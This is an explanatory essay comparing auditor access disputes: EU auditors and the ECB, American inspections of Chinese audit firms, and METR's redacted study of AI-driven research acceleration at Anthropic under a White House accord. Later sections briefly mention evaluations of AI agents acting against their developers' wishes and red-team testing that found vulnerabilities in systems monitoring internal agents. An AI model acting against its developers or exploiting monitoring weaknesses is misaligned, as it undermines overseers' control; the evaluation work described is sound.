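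The auditors had asked for complete files on five banks at different stages of a crisis. They had also asked for the full cycle of recovery planning at eight banks, meaning the plans that banks draw up for restoring their finances and the ECB's assessments of them. According to the ECB's reply, it provided:

- anonymised excerpts from nine recovery plans, with three feedback letters;
- three anonymised files of excerpts from its assessments, feedback letters and joint decisions;
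- three redacted files on banks in trouble;
- a timeline of one unnamed bank's crisis.

The auditors could use the policies and manuals to judge how the ECB had designed its crisis procedures. They found, for example, that its guidance set no objective criteria for deciding that a bank had entered a crisis. But they could not confirm that the procedures worked efficiently in practice. They stated that they were not judging whether the ECB's decisions on individual banks were right, which should have eased much of the fear that they would second-guess the supervisor.

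The ECB replied that it had picked the banks at random and concealed only their identities, which it said the auditors did not need. Anonymity is a sensible precaution, and auditors could still check whether officials had followed each step on time. But the auditors had asked for complete files and in several cases got excerpts. As in the FBI dispute, a large page count does not show whether they received the pages they needed. An auditor who does not know which bank a file concerns also cannot compare it with the bank's own account of events.

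### The audit gap

Before 2014, some national audit offices could examine how their country's authorities supervised banks. They could no longer do this for the largest banks once supervision moved to the ECB, and the Court of Auditors did not gain equivalent audit rights. A committee of EU audit chiefs compared audit rights in 27 of the 28 member states and concluded that "an audit gap has emerged" in the countries whose audit offices had previously had these rights.

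In the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Risky audit gaps in banking supervision* (December 2017), the heads of the German and Dutch audit offices called the gap risky and said it left nobody scrutinising how the ECB supervised banks. They did not think the ECB's reports on its own work were enough.

The ECB denied that the 2016 audit had confirmed any gap, on the grounds that it had given the auditors everything their mandate required. But if the mandate excluded individual decisions and board minutes, no public auditor could examine matters that some national auditors had previously been able to examine, so a narrower reading of the mandate implies a larger gap. The EU had moved a power to a higher level without creating an equally strong right to audit its use there.

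### The 2019 memorandum

Political bodies were slow to take sides. After the 2016 report, the Council of the European Union noted good cooperation between the ECB and the auditors but regretted their disagreement over information. When the auditors examined the Greek bailouts, the ECB invoked banking confidentiality, and the auditors said they could not report on its role, according to New Greek TV's *ECB denies EU auditors access to information on Greek bailouts*. The European Parliament had specifically asked them to analyse that role.

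The Commission also had trouble getting information from the ECB for a legally required review of the supervision system, due by the end of 2015. It first asked in July and signed a memorandum on non-public information in November. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission still did not receive data on individual banks, though the ECB said it had supplied what the Commission requested.

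In January 2019 the auditors appealed to the European Parliament and the member states to support them and, if necessary, change the rules. Bloomberg News' *EU Auditors Up Ante in Fight With ECB Over Document Access* (2019) quotes their president, Klaus-Heiner Lehne, as saying "We are not seeking to audit monetary policy". This concession was useful because it separated bank supervision from interest-rate decisions, for which the ECB most needs independence.

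Seven months later the two institutions announced a memorandum of understanding. According to the European Central Bank's *ECB and ECA agree Memorandum of Understanding* (2019), the auditors can "seek and obtain" all the documents and information they need to audit bank supervision. They read sensitive material about individual banks in a controlled environment on the ECB's premises. The auditors' announcement, *Banking supervision in the EU*, describes this as a guarantee of full access to the information they need.

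The reading-room arrangement addresses the ECB's legitimate concern that a leaked file could start a run on a bank, and it lets the auditors see documents that the ECB had earlier refused or redacted. But the memorandum covers only the ECB's supervisory tasks, so it would not obviously help with another audit like the Greek one. It also reflects the auditors' existing mandate, so Article 27.2 still applies and the two sides could again disagree about which documents an efficiency audit needs. The ECB's announcement mentions no arbiter for such a disagreement and no penalty for refusal. Andrea Enria, who chaired the ECB's Supervisory Board, called the memorandum "a sign of the good-will between both parties".

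Some indirect evidence suggests that access improved. In May 2023 the auditors criticised the ECB for not doing enough to ensure that 110 large banks properly managed the risk of bad loans, Investment Officer reported. The finding concerns how the ECB treated banks as well as how it designed its procedures, and it would have been hard to reach with the material the auditors had in 2016. It does not establish that they received every file they requested.

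### Why one dispute went to court

The Commission was well placed to sue. It can challenge an ECB decision without showing that the decision harmed it, and the Parliament and the Council supported it. The Court of Auditors can bring such a case only to protect its own prerogatives. A refusal to provide audit evidence would probably qualify, so the auditors may have been able to sue but chose not to.

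In court, the auditors would have had a weaker text to rely on than the OLAF regulation. That regulation covered "all" EU bodies and any information they held, so the ECB argued mainly that it was invalid. The auditors would have had to persuade judges that "operational efficiency" in the ECB's statute extends to board minutes and bank files. If the auditors had lost, the narrow reading would have become binding, and ordinary legislation could not have corrected it, because the statute has the same rank as the EU treaties.

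The ECB's 1999 decision was also easy for the Commission to challenge. It was a formal act that excluded OLAF as a whole, so the judges could annul it without looking at any confidential files. The ECB accepted the auditors' right to audit it but argued about particular documents. A court would have had to go through those documents, or types of document, and decide which ones were relevant to efficiency.

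The auditors could not easily get the evidence elsewhere either. National authorities provided about two thirds of the staff in the joint teams that supervised large banks, and each bank had the decisions addressed to it. But the auditors did not audit the national authorities, and they received information about them only through the ECB, apart from a questionnaire. They surveyed the 129 banks, and 69 replied. Three banks complained that the ECB had wrongly denied them a hearing, but the auditors could not check this without the ECB's files.

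A deal was also faster than going to court. The OLAF case took three and a half years from application to judgment, longer than an audit team can wait for its evidence. A memorandum could give the auditors access to the files in time for the next audit, but it left them without a ruling to cite if the ECB stopped cooperating.

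## American inspections of audit firms in China, 2002–2022

American inspectors tried for about fifteen years to examine audit firms in China, but the Chinese government kept them out. They gained access in 2022, after Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of Chinese companies whose auditors they could not inspect. The EU's auditors had no such penalty to enforce their request to the ECB.

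### One set of papers under two laws

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must hire an outside firm to audit its accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those firms. Some proposals would have a similar board oversee the auditors of AI developers. PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, interview its staff and read its work papers, which record the evidence the auditor gathered and the conclusions it drew. The firms under inspection in this dispute are therefore auditors, and their files contain a lot of information about their clients.

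Congress included foreign audit firms in the inspections. Exempting them would have left "a significant loophole" in the protection of American investors, according to legislative history quoted in *Financial Statement Auditors*, a 2025 speech by a PCAOB board member. But most Chinese companies listed in New York used auditors in mainland China, often the local branches of international networks such as KPMG and PwC, and Chinese law governed the auditors' work papers.

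In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission issued rules that limited American access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Chinese authorities also invoked state secrets laws, as the law firm DLA Piper (2022) noted, and regarded foreign inspections in China as infringing its sovereignty. An audit firm in Shanghai could therefore break American law by withholding its papers and Chinese law by handing them over.

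Chinese officials left open the possibility of access, but maintained that they had to review the papers before the PCAOB saw them and that the two governments first needed a cooperative agreement. This position combined a sensitive-information claim with a form of the other-channel claim, since China's own regulators would supervise the firms and decide what to pass on.

China's demand for an agreement was reasonable. Other countries had similar legal requirements, and the PCAOB had signed agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities over more than a decade, according to the board's 2021 report, quoted in Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. The board complained that Chinese authorities kept taking positions that prevented the two sides from completing an agreement or carrying one out. China's demand to read the audit papers first was harder to accept, because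 its government owns some of the listed companies and could remove whatever embarrassed them.

### Early refusals, a lawsuit and a memorandum

The PCAOB had been trying to inspect firms in mainland China since 2007. According to a text republished by the Chinese news portal NetEase, it inspected a few small firms in Hong Kong, but none of the larger ones in international networks, before Chinese authorities stopped it after 2010. In July 2011 an American delegation went to Beijing to negotiate. The PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, described the meeting in the Journal of Accountancy as the start of "accelerated efforts" to reach a cooperative solution.

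In December 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets and oversees the PCAOB, brought an administrative case against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and BDO. The firms had refused to give the SEC work papers it wanted for investigations of possible fraud at Chinese companies. They argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers directly to a foreign regulator.

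While the case was pending, the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance in May 2013. Each side could ask the other for information, including work papers, when it was investigating an audit firm for possible violations. *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information*, by the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that the memorandum did not provide for inspections or address the SEC's own requests.

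The lack of inspections was a serious limitation because an investigation usually starts from a suspicion, whereas routine inspections can uncover poor audits that nobody has complained about. With only the 2013 memorandum, the PCAOB could ask for papers about a suspected violation but had no regular way to discover violations.

In January 2014 an SEC administrative judge rejected the firms' defence, finding that they had taken on American-listed clients knowing that they might be unable to cooperate with the SEC. The judge ordered a six-month suspension for the four largest affiliates, but they appealed and it never took effect. The four settled in February 2015. Each paid $500,000, admitted that it had not produced the papers before the SEC brought the case, and accepted procedures for future requests, under which papers would reach the SEC through the CSRC.

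The SEC won the legal argument but then agreed to get documents through China's regulator. It had little choice, because the firms could not change Chinese law. Suspending all four would also have left many Chinese companies looking for a new auditor at once, and any that failed to find one could have lost their American listings. The PCAOB could in principle also have disciplined firms that did not cooperate or revoked their registration, with much the same effect on their clients.

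A pilot programme of inspections began in 2016. The board soon judged that China was not allowing enough access, and the talks stalled again.

### The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, left regulators less room to avoid that result. Each year the PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting or investigating audit firms "completely". If so, the SEC identifies the listed companies that used those firms. Under the original Act, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of any company that used such a firm for three consecutive years.

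The Act lets the PCAOB judge whether its own access is sufficient. In the disputes over GAO and the FBI, by contrast, the executive branch's own lawyers had ruled on whether it could withhold its records. In 2021 the PCAOB set three criteria for its access: whether it could choose which audits and possible violations to examine, whether it could promptly get, keep and use any relevant document or testimony, and whether it could work in the manner American law required.

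In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not completely inspect or investigate audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. It listed 35 firms in the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong, and the SEC later identified more than 170 companies that used them, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. Because 2021 counted as the first year, trading bans could have begun in 2024.

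The bans would have applied to the listed companies, which had not refused anything and could not order the Chinese government to open the files. But Beijing had reasons to care about them. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 200 Chinese companies worth some $1.3 trillion traded on American exchanges in 2022, and American markets remained an important source of capital for Chinese businesses. These companies made up only about 2.5 percent of the American market by value. The exclusion that the United States threatened would therefore have done much less harm to its own market, relative to that market's size, than to the companies.

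The Congressional Research Service thought the Act had "likely" prompted China to negotiate. The PCAOB was more definite, crediting its access to the leverage Congress had created. The board had an interest in praising Congress, but the timing supports its account. Before the Act, years of talks, a lawsuit and a pilot programme had produced no regular inspections. In April 2022, four months after the determination that started the Act's countdown to a trading ban, the CSRC began to help with document requests in three new investigations, and it signed an agreement in August.

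At the end of December 2022, after the inspectors had gained access, Congress shortened the period from three years to two. The new deadline came too late to explain the agreement, but the Senate had earlier passed a bill to the same effect, and Chinese officials would have known that the bans might come a year sooner. The change mainly affects what happens if China obstructs inspections again.

The Act also requires some companies to disclose government ownership and any Communist Party officials on their boards. These requirements don't help inspectors read audit files, and they made it easier for the Chinese government to see the law as hostile to China in general.

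### What the two sides agreed in August 2022

The PCAOB, the CSRC and the Ministry of Finance signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022, along with two further agreements, one governing inspections and the other investigations, according to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*. The protocol built on arrangements made in the 2010s, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*.

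The SEC did not publish the text of the agreement, reportedly at China's request. Its terms are known from the two governments' summaries, including the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). The Congressional Research Service found that the summaries differed.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing firms and audits | The PCAOB alone chooses, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides communicate thoroughly when planning inspections and investigations |
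| Redaction | Inspectors see complete work papers | Chinese data and overseas-listing laws govern access |
| Personal and other sensitive data | Inspectors see it unredacted under "view only" procedures | The two sides must agree on how to use and protect it |
| Keeping and transferring papers | The PCAOB keeps what it needs | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and transfer them |
| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to everyone who worked on the audits | Chinese authorities take part |

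Some of these differences are smaller than they look. To arrange the visits, the CSRC could learn which firms the board had chosen without having a say in the choice. Chinese officials could also deliver the papers to the inspectors without removing any pages.

The clause on interviews is more worrying. Even if the inspectors can ask anything, an accountant who knows of a problem at a large state-owned client may say less with a Chinese official in the room.

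The "view only" clause is the most useful part of the compromise. It lets inspectors read personal data in full but limits what they can take away, much as the EU's auditors later read sensitive bank files on the ECB's premises. However, a regulator that cannot keep a document may find it harder to prove a violation.

The Congressional Research Service worried that Chinese officials might use their part in the process to steer inspectors away from sensitive state companies, delay investigations, or declare awkward material a state secret. China also required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong, and its data law restricts transfers from the mainland, even to Hong Kong.

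### The first inspections

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022 to inspect KPMG Huazhen, which is based in mainland China, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. According to the board's December *FACT SHEET* (2022), the firms and the Chinese authorities had no influence on which firms were chosen and did not learn of the choice until after the August agreement was signed.

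The inspectors deliberately looked for the kinds of files that China had refused before, including audits of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits, then added one from each of the two firms where the firm had done part of the work for another lead auditor. They added an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. Inspectors who must fix the whole list in advance cannot follow up on what they find in the first files.

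The board reported that it saw thousands of pages without redactions and got every interview it asked for. It tested the transfer clause by requesting one batch of documents halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. On 22 August, four days before the signing, it had also given the CSRC a list of witnesses for its investigations. The CSRC arranged for them to appear, and the board finished taking their testimony on 11 November.

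On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB voted to withdraw its 2021 determinations, which stopped the countdown to a trading ban. The CSRC welcomed the decision, according to the law firm Orrick (2022).

The board's verdict calls for some caution because nobody outside the two governments could check it against the text of the agreement, and the opposite verdict would have disrupted a group of companies worth $1.3 trillion. But the board had published its criteria in advance and chosen difficult cases to test them, so its account is stronger evidence than a general assurance that everyone had cooperated.

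The inspection reports came out in May 2023. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PwC Hong Kong. In the inspectors' view, the auditors in these cases had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The clients' accounts may still be correct, but investors have less reason to believe them.

The rates of 100 and 75 percent are based on only eight audits, and the board picks audits partly because they look risky, so the rates do not describe Chinese auditing as a whole. In 2022 KPMG Huazhen was the lead auditor for 30 companies under the PCAOB's authority and contributed to 77 other audits, according to the PCAOB report on the firm. Erica Williams, then the board's chair, called the rates "unacceptable" but said they were consistent with first inspections in other countries.

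### Whether access has held

The two firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022 audited 40 percent, by market share, of the American-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. In May 2023, Williams expected total coverage to reach 99 percent by the end of that year. The Taipei Times (2023), citing unnamed sources, reported that the next round would cover the audits of about a dozen companies, including the ride-hailing business Didi and Tencent Music.

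By September 2025 the inspections were in their fourth year. The PCAOB had reported critical findings at every firm it had inspected in China and Hong Kong, and had settled disciplinary cases against audit firms there. Its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no determinations in effect at that time, so no company was moving towards a trading ban.

New listings may weaken this coverage. About 70 companies based in mainland China had gone public in the United States in 2025 by that September, and most of them used auditors outside China. Companies can legitimately avoid the risk of a ban by hiring a firm in a country that already admits American inspectors. But such a firm may be too far from the client's operations and records to examine them adequately, and giving inspectors complete access to the firm's papers would not fix that. The board said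 it would examine these audits closely.

Meanwhile, the SEC replaced the PCAOB's leadership. Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, became chairman in February 2026, and he and three other new members replaced people appointed under President Biden (Bramwell 2026, *Logothetis ‘Deeply Honored’ to Be Chosen to Lead PCAOB*). In June, Logothetis outlined plans to overhaul inspections in general (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By August, the board was restructuring several offices and planned to close the one that represented investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

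This does not necessarily mean weaker inspections in China. Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, told senators in February that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the new board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). But the trading ban depends on the board's willingness to declare that China is obstructing it, and a less demanding board could nominally keep its access by requesting fewer difficult files.

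In October 2026 Logothetis spent four days in mainland China, the first visit by a head of the PCAOB since the 2022 agreement. He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the CSRC's chairman and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported the American position that standards would not be lower in China and that cooperation still depended on complete access. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) described the visit as part of an effort to sustain the agreement under closer scrutiny from Washington.

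The Shanghai inspection is an encouraging sign because the Congressional Research Service had feared in 2022 that China would confine the inspectors to Hong Kong. The location does not show which files the inspectors saw.

### Objections to the trading ban

A trading ban hurts the investors it is meant to protect. American shareholders in a banned company would have to sell before the deadline, probably at a poor price, or hold shares they could trade only abroad, if at all. A company that left the American market might also stop publishing the reports American law requires, so its remaining investors would know less about it.

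Defenders of the Act can reply that investors were already bearing a hidden risk, and that the threat worked without the SEC banning anyone. But the threat could work only if China believed it, so Congress had to be willing to accept the losses a ban would cause. If China had refused, the ban would have caused those losses and still left the inspectors without the audit papers.

China could also protect its most sensitive files by taking companies off American exchanges. Two weeks before the August signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would delist from New York. The PCAOB still inspected audits of state-owned companies that autumn, but the Act gives American inspectors no power over a company once it has delisted.

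Beijing objected that one country should not unilaterally supervise firms in another. The CSRC described the 2022 arrangement as "mutual" and "reciprocal" oversight. China's regulators have a legitimate interest in firms they license and in personal data about Chinese citizens. If the United States may use its stock market to obtain unredacted papers from firms in Shanghai, other governments with large markets may do the same to American firms.

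Reciprocity is a good argument for agreed procedures, such as notice, secure handling and an equal right to ask for documents, but a weaker one for leaving the inspections to China. The audited companies had chosen to raise money from American investors, and a Chinese regulator has less reason than an American one to protect those investors, particularly when the Chinese state owns the company.

There is also some evidence that foreign inspections are useful even where local supervision is good. In a 2016 study cited in the board member's 2025 speech, Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign companies listed in the United States had better audits where the PCAOB could inspect their auditors, even in countries with a high-quality local regulator. The finding is a correlation, and countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse.

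## Access by agreement: METR at Anthropic and the White House accord

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models, went into Anthropic in August 2026 at the company's invitation. It was there to study how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing research work. Unlike the American inspectors who read Chinese audit files in 2022, METR had no statute or threat of a trading ban to back it.

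If AI accelerates its own development, a company has less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour in each new model. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and METR's estimate would be direct evidence of whether the company had reached it.

### What METR saw and what it estimated

METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By comparison, the outside researchers who looked into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had six days. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on headcount and AI use, measurements from two main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the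 speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. That list comes from METR's report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of the unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

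METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on how METR did the analysis. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of these tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

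METR judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025.

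### Who controlled publication

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them.

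A table in the report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measurements, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power).

Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The November report is consistent with that statement only if "findings" means the conclusions and not the evidence for them.

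GAO could publish what it liked in its report on DOGE, but it could not reach a conclusion because it had not seen the records. METR did see Anthropic's records and reached a conclusion that may be well founded, but it acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential material that might speed up rival developers. This is a better case for withholding sensitive information than most of those GAO has encountered, because a full account of why Anthropic's research has sped up would also show its rivals how to speed up theirs. If rapid progress is the danger METR was measuring, publishing the details could make it worse, and nobody could take them back.

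But the claim also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and Anthropic alone decided which passages to remove. The company has been fairly open about this. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wanted evaluators to see this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk. A reader of the November report cannot tell which redactions slow a dangerous race and which protect Anthropic's lead, and many probably do both.

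GAO puts sensitive findings in a separate report for a restricted readership. That could work here too, because an unredacted version of METR's report exists. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study and accepts the redactions if they were a condition of it, but he suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A congressional committee could read the report without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, though the committee would have to prevent leaks.

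### What readers can still check

METR's working methods are fairly visible despite the redactions. METR disclosed that it took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Readers can see how much the main estimate changes under different assumptions and compare it with released models' benchmark results.

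They cannot check the estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, or examine what might slow it. Mowshowitz understands METR to have concluded that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. That uncertainty makes the redactions more harmful, because an outside economist or a researcher at another laboratory might have had a better explanation. Readers could reasonably have accepted a summary if the evidence had pointed clearly one way.

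Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised a broader worry in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can issue a short opinion based on private papers because accounting standards define what the opinion means. No such standards define what an AI evaluator's private verdict means, and researchers will find it harder to develop them if the evidence stays secret.

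Cotra's argument is persuasive for evidence about how to measure risk, such as a test's design or the reasons for discounting its result. It is weaker for details of training methods, which other researchers could misuse and may not need in order to set a standard. Anthropic's redactions seem to have included some information of both kinds.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private documents. Anthropic periodically publishes Risk Reports arguing that its models are acceptably safe. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

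*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

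The public statement was literally true, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was lower. But a reader told that Anthropic had "not yet" reached two would not have guessed how close it was, and two is a significant number in the company's policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when Anthropic observes or expects it to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute this to AI.

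In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. By then, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Even a heavily redacted report therefore gave an informed reader enough information to challenge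 the company's description of itself. But Cotra knows METR's researchers, so she has more reason than most readers to trust the redacted parts.

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May 2026 it reviewed the February Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak because of its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also miscounted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence that emerged later, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the basis of the report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

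Three months after that review, METR's staff began their eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR evidently did not lose its access over public criticism in that case.

### An auditor by 31 December

The White House accord covers more companies than the METR agreement but is much less specific about access. President Trump and the heads of AI companies agreed to it on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that it included independent audits, and that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord is voluntary, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as "morally binding".

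The six signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their September commitments had no dates. The White House published some dates on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company committed to | What the commitment leaves open |
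|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, who receives its report and when it finishes |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how soon |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides what the minimum is |
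| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | Whether the meeting takes place |

The audit commitment thus only requires companies to hire someone. Anthropic's summary of the September pledge, that companies would partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", is no more specific. A company that signed a contract on December 31 for a review of its published policies would meet the deadline just as well as one that had given its auditor months with unreleased models and internal files.

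Companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to put minimum standards in place, so an auditor may agree to a scope and a fee before anyone knows which standards it will be checking. The companies will also write those standards themselves. The commitment does not make the board committee a recipient of the auditor's report, though it would be a natural one.

The accord also does not specify what happens to a company that misses a date. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

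The December dates still have some value. In January, reporters and members of Congress can ask each of the six companies whom it hired, and a company with no answer will have broken a public promise. Each developer will also find it harder to argue that an audit would put it at a disadvantage when five others have agreed to the same thing. The White House was considering giving the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and any such rule would have to settle the questions the accord leaves open.

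Outsiders may struggle to learn how the government follows up. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and his office writes the rule on GAO's access to intelligence agencies. If Congress asked GAO to review the accord, officials might try to treat some of the records as intelligence, although hiring deadlines have little to do with intelligence work.

### Four levels of assurance

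In January 2026, eight months before the accord, Brundage and colleagues had proposed a vocabulary that could have made the audit commitment more precise. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. More confidence requires more access:

- At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, with limited access, and relies heavily on what the company supplies.
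- The second requires more non-public information and looks at how the company is run as well as at its models, so the auditor depends less on the company's word.
- The third moves towards continuing access, so that the auditor can notice changes between formal reviews.
- The fourth is meant to withstand deliberate deception by the company, and would be strong enough to support an international agreement.

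The paper treats the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The upper two levels need further technical research. If the accord had named even the first level, a company could not have met it with a review of published documents.

METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to the second level than the first, since it included internal research data and interviews. But METR was answering a narrow question about acceleration and did not audit the whole company. It also worked largely from data that Anthropic held. Nothing suggests that Anthropic tampered with the data, but METR would have had difficulty detecting careful tampering. The fourth level is supposed to solve this problem.

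The levels describe how much an auditor can know, not how much it can publish, so a company could allow an excellent audit and then redact most of the report. Brundage and colleagues also propose a PCAOB-style overseer of AI auditors, which would help with this. As the PCAOB does with auditors' work papers, the overseer could read METR's unredacted evidence and tell the public whether that evidence supported the estimate, without disclosing Anthropic's methods.

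Such an overseer would need its own right of access. If it depended on developers' consent, a company could redact the auditor's report and then refuse to let the overseer see what was missing. For years, even the PCAOB could not read audit files in China, although American law required the firms to open them.

### What consent provides, and what a developer can withdraw

An invited evaluator can often start sooner than one with a legal right of access, and can examine things that no statute covers. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, none of the four companies made further redactions important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions in November may therefore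 have been due more to the subject than to access by agreement in general.

Developers have also let evaluators attack their safeguards. A METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR did a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to *Bot Mutiny*, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Staff who want the help will explain how a system works and where it might fail, whereas an agency that is merely obeying the law can hand over the documents and leave the auditor to work out the rest.

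Because access requires the developer's consent, the developer can also choose its evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Several evaluators can cover more subjects than one, but a company with a choice can give the most interesting work to whichever is least troublesome. METR is well funded, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs a developer's permission to do this work, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access.

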